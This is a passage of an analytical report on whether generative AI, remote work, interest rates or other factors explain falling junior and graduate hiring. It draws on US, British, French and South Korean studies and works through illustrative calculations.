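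Even on these estimates, remote work leaves much of the fall unexplained. In an occupation like carpentry, one standard deviation below average in exposure to remote work, the junior share should have fallen about 2.5 points less than average by 2025. If the average fall was 8 to 11 points, the share must have fallen by very roughly 6 to 8 points even in jobs that people rarely do from home. Something that affected nearly every occupation, perhaps the general slowdown in hiring, may matter more than either remote work or AI. Tedeschi (2026) similarly finds, in *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market*, that employment rates since December 2019 have fallen slightly more among young people without degrees than among young graduates.

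### Tests of the result

Lambert and Schindler checked whether the two exposures overlap too closely to separate. They found that the overlap widened the margins of error by about a third to a half, which is tolerable with this much data.

A harder problem is that one cause may be measured better than the other. If AI caused the whole decline but the exposure scores measured it badly, a regression could wrongly attribute the decline to remote work. Lambert and Schindler simulated this case 500 times at each of several levels of random error. They counted a run as misleading if the estimated effect of remote work was significant and at least three times as large as that of AI, and the effect of AI was insignificant. Even when the scores contained as much error as information, only 7% of runs for hires were misleading, and none of those for advertisements were.

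However, that standard for a misleading run is strict. In the runs for hires with the most error, the typical estimate was −1.02 for remote work and −0.93 for AI, so about half of the effect was attributed to remote work, which had not caused any of it. The errors in exposure scores may also not be random, since the 2023 ratings could be wrong about whole families of jobs.

The results also depend on how remote work is measured. Lambert and Schindler tried a simpler index that classes each occupation as possible or impossible to do from home. With that index, AI exposure still predicted a lower junior share of hires in five of six comparisons, though one of the five was significant only at the 10% level. Remote work predicted a lower share in all six. They correctly report that remote work had the larger effect in 22 of 24 comparisons across all their measures, but this does not show that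 AI had no effect.

They also left out each of 18 broad occupational groups in turn. Without office and administrative support, AI's estimate in the comparison of firms goes from −0.45 to −1.03, close to remote work's −1.14, and both are significant. Many clerical jobs, such as receptionist, are highly exposed to AI but hard to do from home. These jobs are like the five occupations in the invented economy that are exposed only to AI, and much of the evidence against the AI explanation in the hiring data seems to come from them.

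Clerical jobs may be a poor test of AI's effect, because nearly all the receptionists a company hires probably count as junior. If a chatbot lets the company hire five receptionists instead of ten, the junior share of its receptionist hires stays close to 100%. The advertisements are stronger evidence for Lambert and Schindler, since AI's effect in that data is close to zero whether or not clerical jobs are included.

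### Employers that offered remote work

Exposure to remote work measures only whether a job could be done remotely, so Lambert and Schindler also looked at whether employers offered remote jobs. They matched employers with similar exposure to both AI and remote work, and found that the junior share of hires fell by about one percentage point more at those that had advertised any remote or hybrid job in 2021–22 than at those that had not.

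This makes it less likely that the result comes from a flaw in the exposure scores. But Lambert and Schindler had no equivalent record of which firms used AI. Deming cites research by Gregor Schubert showing that firms that adopted remote-work technology during the pandemic were more likely to invest in AI later, so some of the one-point difference could be due to AI.

Emanuel and her co-authors studied unemployment instead of hiring. Among graduates under 29, the unemployment rate rose from an average of 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while among older graduates it fell from 1.9% to 1.8%. The researchers then divided occupations by whether people can do them remotely. Young graduates' unemployment rose by almost a percentage point in remote-capable jobs such as software engineering. In other jobs, such as mechanical engineering, young graduates' unemployment rose relative to older graduates'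 in 2020 but soon returned to normal.

Emanuel and her co-authors estimate that remote work can explain 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it treats the whole difference between the two kinds of job as an effect of remote work. Software and finance also went through a hiring boom and a rise in interest rates in those years, so 64% is probably too high. They also find that the pattern persists among jobs with similar AI exposure, which makes AI a less likely explanation but does not rule out the hiring boom or interest rates. The public radio station KSMU (2026) reports that Harrington accepts the story could change as AI develops.

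### The reply from the payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who conducted the Stanford payroll study, tested the remote-work explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure. When they compared occupations with similar amounts of remote work, the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations narrowed from 17.9 points to 15.2. In the larger set of firms with records since 2021, it shrank only from 19.3 points to 18.5.

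They also found that, among jobs people can't do remotely, young workers did worse in the occupations more exposed to AI, which include bank tellers, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists. Remote work can't easily explain that, although programmers who couldn't find work might have competed for some of these jobs.

This seems to contradict a column in The Irish Times, which gives receptionists as an example of a job with high AI exposure where junior hiring has held up better. Both could be right. The column describes Lambert and Schindler's results, which concern the junior share of hires, while the payroll study counts employees. If companies employ fewer receptionists, the number of young receptionists falls even if the junior share of hires doesn't.

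Brynjolfsson and colleagues then applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll records, using the young share of new hires, and got the opposite result. With both AI exposure and remote work in the regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure lowered the young share of hires by 1.52 points between 2019 and 2025. The same increase in remote work raised it by 0.59 points, which is significant only at the 10% level. However, the AI estimate also moved by 0.59 points between 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic and ChatGPT, so some of the later movement may be ordinary fluctuation.

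| | Lambert and Schindler | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Records of hires | Online profiles in four countries | US payrolls at ADP's clients |
| Who counts as junior | People in the two lowest job levels | Young workers, by age |
| Effect of AI with both causes included | Mostly disappears | Grows |
| Effect of remote work with both included | Mostly remains | Disappears or reverses |

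Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the results differ mainly because the records differ, but they acknowledge that the definition of "junior" could also matter. Defining it by job level rather than age may include a 45-year-old who becomes a warehouse labourer and exclude a 25-year-old whom a bank hires as a senior analyst. About two thirds of all US hires in 2019 were junior by job level, so Lambert and Schindler's measure covers far more than graduates' first jobs.

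Age is closer than seniority to what graduates worry about, and payrolls record age more reliably than online profiles record seniority. But ADP's clients are an unusual group of firms, and Lambert and Schindler found falls of a similar size in four countries. The most reasonable reading is that remote work has probably reduced the hiring of beginners, but the claim that it leaves little for AI to explain depends too much on which records and measures are used.

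Lambert and Schindler claim less than some headlines about their work. They say their findings concern only the relative hiring of junior and senior workers up to 2025, and don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market. If AI led a firm to cut its yearly hiring from 60 juniors and 40 seniors to 30 and 20, half the openings for juniors would disappear but the junior share would stay at 60%. They also don't dispute studies that avoid exposure scores, such as Raymond and Dillon's study of Copilot, which relies on contract dates that have no obvious connection with remote work.

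### How remote work may have prepared the way for AI

Deming thinks remote work and AI acted in sequence, so he considers it a mistake to treat them as competing explanations. In his account, entry-level office jobs had combined routine work with apprenticeship. Remote work made the apprenticeship harder for firms to provide, and AI then gave them a cheap way to do the routine work.

Remote work also made it easier to recruit experienced people instead of training new ones. In 2019, fewer than 4% of workers lived more than 50 miles from their workplace, but the share among recent hires is now above 12%. A firm in Ohio that once had to train its own analysts can now hire one with five years' experience who lives in Texas.

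Deming also argues that remote work put office tasks into a form that software can handle. Before the pandemic, a clerk at an insurance company might have taken a query from a colleague across the room and answered it from memory. When everyone went home, the query became a numbered ticket with a written history and a link to the customer's file. A language model can work through that ticket, but it could not have taken part in the conversation. Deming compares this change to the shipping container, whose standard size let ports automate cargo handling.

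The timing fits his account. The junior share of hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. Since firms were slow to adopt AI, he suggests that a better starting point for measuring its effects is May 2025, when Anthropic released its programming agent Claude Code. If he is right, most of Lambert and Schindler's data are too early to show those effects.

If remote work makes jobs easier to automate, junior hiring should fall especially far where exposure to both remote work and AI is high. Lambert and Schindler tested for this extra fall and found no sign of it in three of their four main comparisons. In the fourth, the junior share fell by less than the two separate effects would imply. These results are evidence against a strong interaction up to 2025, but only weak evidence about the newer systems that carry out whole tasks.

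Deming also doubts that AI will continue to affect mainly young workers. It would have to remain good enough to replace juniors but not their managers, and he doesn't expect this to last if AI keeps improving. Experienced staff would then be affected too, and the gap between young and older workers could narrow even as AI's effect on jobs grew.

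## Unemployment among recent graduates, up to the class of 2026

If employers hire fewer beginners, whether because of AI, remote work or expensive credit, more graduates should be out of work. Unemployment among recent US graduates has risen by about two percentage points since 2019. But the class of 2026 fared much like the classes just before it in its first summer, even though it entered the job market when AI was more capable than ever. Surveys also show that most people who miss out on an office job end up doing something else, so unemployment is a poor measure of what graduates fear.

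### Who counts as unemployed

In official US statistics, people are unemployed if they had no work in the survey's reference week, were available for work, and had made specific efforts to find a job within the previous four weeks (*Unemployment Level*, 2026, from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service). The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is everyone either working or unemployed.

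A trained programmer who works ten hours a week in a café counts as employed. One who stopped applying after many rejections, or who started a master's degree to wait for a better job market, is usually outside the labour force and so isn't counted in the unemployment rate.

The unemployment rate can fall because people stop looking for work. Suppose 80 young people are in the labour force and eight of them are unemployed, a rate of 10%. If two of the eight stop looking, the rate falls to 6 ÷ 78, or 7.7%, though nobody has found a job.

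Changes in labour force participation complicate comparisons of unemployment between graduates and other young people. Waldron, in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, reports that participation fell by 2.6 percentage points among young non-graduates between 2006 and 2025, but by only 0.8 points among young graduates. If some of the non-graduates who left the labour force would otherwise have been unemployed, their leaving lowered the non-graduate unemployment rate without improving job prospects, and the advantage of having a degree seems to have shrunk more than it has.

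### The New York Fed's figures

Most news reports about graduate unemployment use a series from the New York Fed, which covers people aged 22 to 27 who have at least a bachelor's degree and have left education. *The job market outlook for recent graduates* (Harrington, 2026) gives the series' figures for 2025, when 5.6% of recent graduates were unemployed, compared with 7.8% of workers in the same age band, 4.2% of all workers and 3.1% of all graduates.

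Recent graduates are still less likely to be unemployed than other people their age. *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) notes that this gap is shrinking, while the gap between recent graduates and graduates of all ages seems to be widening.

Headlines more often compare recent graduates with all workers. In June 2026 the unemployment rates were 5.7% and 4.1%, according to NPR. For decades recent graduates had the lower rate. Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, finds that the gap is now the widest on record and dates the reversal to early 2019. That was before the pandemic and ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it. The comparison is also a bit unfair to graduates, because most workers already have a job and only need to keep it. When firms hire little and dismiss few people, the gap widens whatever the reason for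 the slow hiring.

Most of the rise is recent, however. The rate for recent graduates was 3.6% in March 2019 and 5.6% in March 2026, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), an article on the local news site FingerLakes1.com. SIEPR puts the increase over the three years to early 2026 at 1.6 percentage points, so the rate was about 4% in early 2023. That timing fits AI and high interest rates about equally well as causes.

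In its November 2026 update, the New York Fed put unemployment among recent graduates at 5.2% in the third quarter, the lowest for more than a year. The table also gives earlier quarterly figures from the bank's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, Quartz (2026) and Meng and Chen. Underemployment is the share of working graduates whose jobs don't usually require a degree. The last column combines the two rates to give the share of all recent graduates in the labour force who have a job that usually requires a degree.

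| Quarter | Unemployed | Underemployed | In a graduate job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 5.7% | 42.5% | 54.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.7% | 41.5% | 55.2% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 5.6% | 42% | 54.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 5.2% | 42.5% | 54.5% |

Unemployment fell by half a point during 2026, but the share in graduate jobs did not rise. The fall seems to have come from graduates taking jobs that don't need a degree, although changes this small could be due to chance. The bank cautions that these jobs are not always low-paid or unskilled, and that some graduates use them to gain experience before moving on.

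### The first summer of the class of 2026

Fairlie and Wu studied the newest graduates, using Current Population Survey data on people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree is a bachelor's and who are no longer enrolled. They compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years.

Unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, as each new class starts to look for work. Comparing July with the previous March will therefore show a jump almost every year, with or without AI. Fairlie and Wu chose 2026 because they think it may be the first year in which workplaces used AI widely enough for its effect on graduates to show. They did not pick a single start date for AI's effect, because economists don't agree on one, and they avoided earlier baselines because the pandemic had distorted them.

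The unemployment rate in this group was 7.3% in summer 2026. TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) reports rates of 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024. The 2026 rate rose in June and then began to fall, as in other years. The 7.3% figure is higher than the New York Fed's largely because Fairlie and Wu measured a younger group during the worst months of the year.

Fairlie and Wu then added what they call the "sidelined unemployed", people who say they want a job but aren't actively searching and so aren't counted in the official rate. Including them raises the rate by nearly two points, to about 9%, but this broader rate still shows no statistically significant increase in 2026. That makes it less likely that the official rate misses a large group of discouraged graduates. The study can't rule out that more graduates have gone back to university, because it excludes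 anyone enrolled.

They also compared recent graduates with graduates aged 30 to 49, who would also be affected by any general slump in graduate work, and with people aged 22 to 25 without a degree, who would also be affected by any general slump in youth hiring. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to either group.

Finally, they tested whether unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations more exposed to AI or easier to do remotely. They found some evidence of a link with remote work, which modestly supports Emanuel and her co-authors. But the survey sorts unemployed people by their last job, so this test provides little information about graduates looking for their first one.

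### How large an effect the survey could miss

The Current Population Survey has few recent graduates in it, so "no significant rise" leaves room for a real one. Atkinson and Yamco of the Dallas Fed describe it as a rotating panel of around 100,000 people. Suppose about 1% of them belong to Fairlie and Wu's group, which gives 1,000 a month. Many of these people appear in more than one month, and asking the same person three times is less informative than asking three people, so a whole summer might be worth about 2,000 separate answers. With unemployment at 7.3%, the standard error for one summer would be

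√(0.073 × 0.927 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.0058, or 0.58 percentage points.

Comparing that summer with the average of four earlier ones of the same size raises the standard error to

0.58 × √(1 + ¼) ≈ 0.65 points.

The 95% margin would then be about 1.3 points in either direction, and wider after subtracting the change in another group. These assumptions are rough, but they suggest that AI could have put one extra graduate in every hundred out of work without Fairlie and Wu being able to detect it.

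It could hardly have raised unemployment much more than that, unless something else was lowering the rate at the same time. In the ADP payroll records, the fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations equalled about 6% of all young workers in the sample. If everyone in that 6% had become unemployed, the unemployment rate would have risen by about six points, which even a small survey would have shown. If one in six of them had, the rise would have been one point and could have gone unnoticed. So either most of the young people who didn't get those jobs did something else, or ADP's clients cut back more than other employers did. Both are probably partly true.

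The size of the sample also helps explain why Fairlie and Wu's result seems to conflict with *Graduating into Disruption*, the Census Bureau study that found graduates of the most exposed majors five percentage points less likely to have any work soon after leaving university. That figure concerns the most exposed tenth of majors. If they produce a tenth of all graduates, a loss of five points among them lowers employment among graduates as a whole by

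5 × 0.1 = 0.5 points.

Half a point is far too small for the survey to detect. So a computing graduate could be right that her classmates are struggling far more than earlier classes did, even while unemployment among all graduates looks normal.

### How unemployment can stay flat while office hiring falls

In a hypothetical class of 100 graduates, 40 start office jobs exposed to AI in a normal year. In a later year, employers fill only 32 such jobs, a fifth fewer. Of the eight graduates who miss out, four take other jobs that need a degree (such as teaching), one takes a restaurant job, and three go back to university.

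| | Normal year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Office jobs exposed to AI | 40 | 32 |
| Other jobs that need a degree | 10 | 14 |
| Jobs that don't need a degree | 35 | 36 |
| Unemployed | 5 | 5 |
| Studying or not looking for work | 10 | 13 |
| Unemployment rate | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| Underemployment rate | 41% | 44% |

Hiring into AI-exposed jobs has fallen by 20%, but the unemployment rate has risen by only about 0.2 percentage points, from 5 ÷ 90 (5.56%) to 5 ÷ 87 (5.75%). It rose only because the three who went back to university left the labour force, so the same five unemployed people make up a slightly larger share of it.

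Underemployment is a better warning sign in this example, although only one more graduate has taken a job that doesn't need a degree. If all eight had, the rate would have risen from 41% to 51%. The actual share of recent graduates in such jobs has risen only slightly over the last three years and is lower than in 2017, according to *Class of 2026*, an analysis by the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. So if AI has closed many office jobs to graduates, most of those affected have probably found other jobs that need a degree or stayed in education. The national survey that Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared with the ADP records supports this, since it shows young people's employment in exposed occupations growing in schools, hospitals and public offices.

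Graduates who return to university only postpone the problem of finding a job. If 3% of the classes of 2025 and 2026 chose a master's degree because the job market was bad, they will compete for jobs with the classes of 2027 and 2028.

### The step from study into work

Data on people moving from one situation to another can show changes that the unemployment rate does not. Atkinson and Yamco used the same survey to follow people aged 20 to 24 and those aged 25 to 55. They divided occupations into three groups by AI exposure, each with about a third of employment, and averaged the results over 12 months to reduce noise.

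Between November 2022 and September 2025, the share of the younger group working in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4% to 15.5%. Young people in these jobs did not become more likely to lose them. Unemployed people became less likely to find work, in both age groups and at every level of exposure.

The difference appeared among people entering the labour force, many of whom came straight from education. Atkinson and Yamco measured how often entrants found work in their first month instead of becoming unemployed. For young entrants, that rate held steady only in the jobs least exposed to AI. In the most exposed jobs, it fell by more than three percentage points from its peak in November 2023. They also checked earlier business cycles and concluded that this pattern isn't normal in a downturn.

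This is fairly good evidence that jobs exposed to AI have become harder to enter, and it matches what graduates describe. But the comparison starts from a peak, which tends to exaggerate a fall, and many people aged 20 to 24 never went to college. Atkinson and Yamco also accept that another factor linked to AI exposure, such as education, could be responsible.

Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic reached a similar result with their measure of observed use. The rate at which young workers found jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by 14%, though the fall was only marginally significant. Meng and Chen found no such fall, but their estimate is too imprecise to contradict the 14% figure.

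Even if all of this were due to AI, it would barely show in the national unemployment rate. Atkinson and Yamco note that people aged 20 to 24 make up only about 9% of the labour force. If the 0.9-point fall in their employment had all turned into unemployment, the national rate would have risen by

0.9 × 0.09 ≈ 0.08,

or about a tenth of a percentage point. National unemployment figures are therefore almost useless for judging whether AI is hurting beginners.

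Some graduates may have lost jobs as well as failing to get them. Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of this in Californian unemployment claims. California is also one of the few states where Frank and colleagues saw unemployment risk in computing jobs rise after ChatGPT's release. The state has a large technology industry, so it may be an early example of AI's effect elsewhere, or its employers may just have had more overhiring to reverse.

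### Young people without degrees

Over the last two to three years, unemployment rose by similar amounts among young graduates and young people without a degree, even though AI can do much less of the work done by those without a degree. EPI scored occupations by their exposure to AI, with the average occupation at zero. Graduates aged 22 to 27 had a mean score of 1.00, and people of the same age without a degree had a mean of −0.61. If AI were the main reason for young people's difficulties, unemployment should have risen much more among the graduates.

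The economists Adam Ozimek and Nathan Goldschlag have likewise found weakness among young people both with and without degrees. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) points to slower summer hiring of teenagers, including in the sectors that AI affects least, where it is unlikely to be the cause.

EPI's comparison could understate AI's effect, because a graduate who can't find work as an analyst may take a hotel reception job that would otherwise have gone to someone without a degree. AI would then raise unemployment similarly in both groups. But if this were happening on a large scale, many more graduates would be working in jobs that don't need a degree, and there has been only a slight increase. The comparison is therefore good evidence that something other than AI has weakened the whole youth job market, though it doesn't rule out a smaller additional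 effect from AI.

EPI's other main argument, that 85% of young graduates work in occupational groups that have grown since 2023, is weaker because these groups are very broad. The largest, professional and related occupations, grew by 3.1% and includes nurses and teachers as well as programmers. The growth figures also cover workers of all ages, so they would show the same growth even if employers had replaced every beginner with an older worker.

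In a St. Louis Fed analysis, Rodgers and Kassens tried to measure how much each of several causes contributed by relating people's chances of having a job to conditions in their state each month. The table gives their results for recent graduates from April 2023 to December 2025, in percentage points.

| | Unemployment rate | Share in work |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer job openings | +2.20 | −2.64 |
| More demand for AI skills | +1.68 | −0.79 |
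| Shrinking manufacturing | −1.60 | +2.22 |
| Immigration and women's federal jobs | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| Total predicted change | +2.18 | −1.06 |
| Actual change | +1.98 | −3.23 |

The ranking of the two main causes may be right, but the sizes of their estimated effects are hard to believe. Demand for AI skills alone appears to explain 85% of the rise in unemployment, and fewer openings appear to explain more than all of it. The total is close to the actual change only because the decline of manufacturing supposedly reduced graduate unemployment by 1.6 points, and it isn't clear why it would. The five factors together predict only a third of the actual fall in the share of graduates in work.

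When several conditions change together across states, a regression can easily overstate the effect of some and understate the effect of others. The table is therefore weak evidence for any particular percentage, including the finding that AI demand explains about a third of the rise in unemployment among all 18- to 24-year-olds.

Their results for people without a degree are also hard to reconcile with EPI's. Among new entrants with no more than a high school diploma, unemployment rose by 0.19 percentage points, a tenth of the rise among recent graduates, but it rose by 12.75 points among Black new entrants with the same education. EPI studied all non-graduates aged 22 to 27, many of whom have worked for years, while Rodgers and Kassens studied people just starting out. Both used the Current Population Survey, and figures for such narrow groups can vary a lot by chance, so neither study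 establishes how much worse graduates have done.

### The estimate of 1.5 million missing office jobs

Another approach is to compare white-collar employment with its pre-pandemic trend. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States is 1.5 million white-collar jobs short of that trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The organisations attribute the shortfall to a lack of hiring, with little contribution from layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

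Only about half of the 1.5 million is therefore an actual decline. The rest is expected growth that did not happen, and its size depends on how fast one thinks office employment should have grown.

An earlier estimate by Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, was twice as high. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon compared employment in early 2026 with the pre-pandemic trend in three sectors and found shortfalls of roughly 2 million jobs in professional and business services, about 735,000 in finance and about 246,000 in information. Both estimates came from the same institute within a year, and the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the choice of jobs and trend.

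According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), these core white-collar sectors employ roughly 32 million people, about a fifth of American workers. Their employment peaked in November 2022 and had fallen 1.9%, or about 600,000 jobs, by early 2026. From 2010 to 2019, they added an average of 569,000 jobs a year. The table gives a rough estimate of how many jobs would be missing after three years under different assumptions about normal growth.

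| Assumed normal growth | Growth that didn't happen | Actual fall | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 569,000 a year, as in 2010–19 | 1.7 million | 0.6 million | 2.3 million |
| Half of that | 0.9 million | 0.6 million | 1.5 million |
| None | 0 | 0.6 million | 0.6 million |

The 2010s probably set too high a standard for hiring. Unemployment was very high at the start of the decade because of the financial crisis, so firms could expand for years by hiring people without jobs. By 2022 few such people were left, and a large generation was retiring.

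Levanon reasonably argues that the shortfall is not just lingering damage from the pandemic, because employment in these sectors had essentially returned to its old trend by late 2022 and fell behind afterwards. He also notes that the shortfall extends well beyond technology. However, the return to trend came at the height of the hiring boom. If firms had hired more people than they needed, they could not have kept employment at that level.

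Output in these sectors has kept growing while employment has shrunk, so each worker now produces more. AI could be the reason, and an ordinary recession would not usually look like this. But a company that overhired in 2021 can also produce just as much after it stops replacing people who leave. The estimates cover workers of all ages and don't show how many of the missing jobs would have gone to graduates. An office job that a firm never created counts towards the 1.5 million even if the graduate who would have filled it now works in a hospital.

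## Young workers in Britain, France, South Korea and Germany

As in the United States, young people in Britain, France and South Korea have lost ground since 2022 in the firms or jobs most exposed to AI. Suspected causes that exist only in the United States, such as the 2022 change in how companies deduct research spending, therefore can't fully explain the decline. AI isn't necessarily the common cause, though, because remote work and expensive credit affected other countries too.

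Comparing these countries is a poor way to separate the effects of AI from those of higher interest rates, because rates rose in all of them at around the same time. The Bank of Korea began raising rates in August 2021, the Bank of England in December 2021 and the European Central Bank in July 2022. All three, like the Federal Reserve, started before ChatGPT's release. The increases ranged from three percentage points in South Korea to more than five in Britain. If higher rates were the main cause of job losses among young workers, those losses should have been smaller in South Korea than in Britain, but researchers have measured them too differently to compare.

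The OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) reports that the unemployment gap between young workers and everyone else has widened across its mostly rich member countries, particularly for graduates. The trend began before large language models, and the OECD says current evidence does not show that AI is responsible. But unemployment figures don't count graduates who settle for other work, so studies of firms and hiring are more informative.

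### Exposed firms in Britain

In *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Teeselink, 2025), Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, used a difference-in-differences design to compare British firms and occupations more exposed to language models with those less exposed, before and after ChatGPT's release. The study covers 2021 to 2025 and finds that highly exposed firms reduced employment, mainly in junior positions. Teeselink says in an interview that the research looks at how the effects differ between firms as well as between occupations (Singh, 2026, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*).

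This design measures a firm's exposure by the work its staff do, so companies that buy AI because they are already growing can't distort the result as they can in the American studies of adopters. But exposed firms are mostly office employers, and anything else that hurt office employers after 2022 would produce the same pattern. The data also begin less than two years before ChatGPT's release, during the pandemic recovery, so they can't show whether exposed firms were returning to their earlier size.

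British job advertisements also weakened. Henseke and colleagues estimated that by mid-2025 there were 5.5% fewer than if hiring patterns from before ChatGPT had continued. This modest shortfall covers jobs for people of all ages. The results also varied with the model that rated the tasks, so the estimate is rough.

Oliver Nash of the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, urged caution in its newsletter about headlines blaming AI for the fall in graduate hiring. He pointed to other possible causes, including economic uncertainty, reduced hiring after the pandemic and more offshoring. The effects of offshoring are particularly hard to separate from those of AI, because employers can use either for the same routine written work.

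### Britain's payroll tax and minimum wage

Hiring a beginner in Britain also became more expensive. In April 2025 the government raised employers' National Insurance, a payroll tax, from 13.8% to 15%, and lowered the yearly pay at which it starts from £9,100 to £5,000. In the same month, the minimum wage for people aged 21 and over rose from £11.44 to £12.21 an hour. The table shows how these changes affected the cost of employing two hypothetical 22-year-olds, counting only pay and the tax and ignoring the allowance that reduces some employers' bills.

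| Full-time employee | Yearly cost before | Yearly cost after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant on the minimum wage, 37.5 hours a week | £24,130 | £26,630 | 10.4% |
| Graduate trainee on £30,000 | £32,880 | £33,750 | 2.6% |

The cost of employing the shop assistant rose four times as fast in percentage terms. These changes should therefore have hurt young people in shops and restaurants more than those in offices. That would make jobs exposed to AI look better when compared with less exposed ones, and so hide part of any damage from AI.

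The government announced the tax rise in October 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's release, so it also can't explain why exposed firms cut junior posts before then. It could still have made a weak market worse. Employers pay no National Insurance on most employees under 21, so the higher tax made a new graduate more expensive relative to an 18-year-old. An extra £870 per trainee might have led a company already unsure about its graduate scheme to hire fewer graduates.

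### Permanent contracts in France

In France, the clearest change is in permanent contracts (CDIs), which strongly protect employees against dismissal. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for France's central bank by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that since the end of 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

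Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that people aged 21 to 29 are getting 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year. The broadcaster Franceinfo reported a fall of nearly 30% in the most exposed occupations, according to a 2026 Chinese-language post by 漆园隐吏在巴黎. If both figures describe the same jobs, employers used to sign about 250,000 such contracts a year and now sign about 175,000.

These 75,000 contracts may not all be lost jobs. An employer unsure how much work AI will take over may offer a graduate a one-year contract instead of a permanent one, which counts as a lost permanent hire even though the graduate has a job. Short contracts are already normal at this age, with 54.7% of French employees under 24 on one in 2024, according to La Tribune (2026).

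According to Meng and Chen, the French evidence shows lower hiring and fewer contract terminations among young workers in highly exposed jobs. That fits a market in which people with permanent contracts hold on to them. Across the whole economy, however, Merlin (2026), in *Voluntary resignations and compulsory redundancies*, found that since 2020 more young people had been leaving permanent contracts after their first few years of work.

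Firms that reported intensive AI use did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. This resembles the Danish result and makes mass replacement of staff by 2026 unlikely. The lost hires would barely change total employment anyway. *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that about 4.5 million French employees work in the most exposed jobs, with accounting, administrative and secretarial staff at the top of the list. A loss of 75,000 hires a year is less than 2% of that workforce, and fewer departures would offset part of the loss.

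*Avec l’essor de l’intelligence artificielle générative* (2026), from the French statistics office Insee, finds that employment in computing is falling in both France and the United States, mainly among young entrants. US tax law, one explanation for the American decline, can't be the main reason in France because it doesn't apply to French employers' domestic research, but a worldwide end to the technology hiring boom could be. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, concluded in June 2026 that employment of young workers seemed to be slowing but that it was too early to determine AI's total effect.

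### How job protection shifts losses to outsiders

Job protection affects which workers a slowdown hurts. Two hypothetical firms each have 200 office staff. In a normal year, each loses 20 people and hires 20 graduates to replace them. Both firms now want ten fewer staff.

| | Dismissal is cheap | Dismissal is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start | 200 | 200 |
| Ordinary leavers | 20 | 20 |
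| Dismissals | 5 | 0 |
| Graduates hired | 15 | 10 |
| Staff at the end | 190 | 190 |
| Fall in graduate hiring | 25% | 50% |

The firms shrink by the same amount, but graduate hiring falls twice as much where dismissal is expensive. Economists call the protected staff insiders and job seekers outsiders. Young workers on fixed-term contracts are in between, since their employers can let the contracts expire.

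The effect can reinforce itself, because workers in protected jobs resign less often when they might struggle to find another, which leaves fewer posts to fill.

This makes the French 30% hard to compare with American results, because the same drop in demand for junior work could reduce permanent hiring more in France than in the United States. But employment protection can't be the whole reason firms cut hiring rather than dismiss staff. American firms can dismiss people easily, yet they also adjusted mainly by hiring less, and leaving a vacancy unfilled costs little in any country.

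Some French politicians and employers want to reduce the difference by making permanent contracts for young people easier to end, an idea La Tribune describes as controversial. In the example, that might raise graduate hiring, but the graduates would be the first to lose their jobs in the next slowdown.

### South Korea's 285,000 lost jobs

The largest reported losses are in South Korea. The Bank of Korea, the central bank, published a paper in August 2026 on whether AI is to blame for the fall in youth employment. Prokerala's *AI-exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026) reports that 15- to 29-year-olds had 285,000 fewer jobs in June 2026 than four years earlier. Sectors highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of the lost jobs, or 94%. People in their fifties gained 230,000 jobs over the same period.

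The 94% figure is less striking than it sounds, because 173,000, or 75%, of the jobs that people in their fifties gained were also in highly exposed sectors. The category seems broad enough to include most job gains and losses in South Korea. The contrast between the age groups is better evidence, because these sectors were adding older workers while employing fewer young ones.

South Korea also has one of the world's lowest birth rates, and its population aged 15 to 29 has been shrinking by roughly 2% a year, or about 8% over the four years. If the same share of young people had stayed in work, youth employment would have fallen by about 8% even without AI. From a starting level of 3.5 million young workers, that would be a loss of 280,000 jobs, almost the entire fall. From 2.5 million, it would be 200,000. Population decline could therefore account for most of the fall.

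The smaller young population explains the pattern across industries less well. Xinhua's *AI proliferation threatens S. Korean youth jobs, central bank report warns* (2026) gives the falls in youth jobs in four industries. The last column shows roughly how much of each fall would be left unexplained if an 8% smaller young population had affected every industry equally.

| Industry | Fall in young employment | Fall beyond population decline |
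|---|---|---|
| Information services | 31.4% | 25% |
| Publishing, which includes software | 27.4% | 21% |
| Computer programming | 16.6% | 9% |
| Professional services | 11.6% | 4% |

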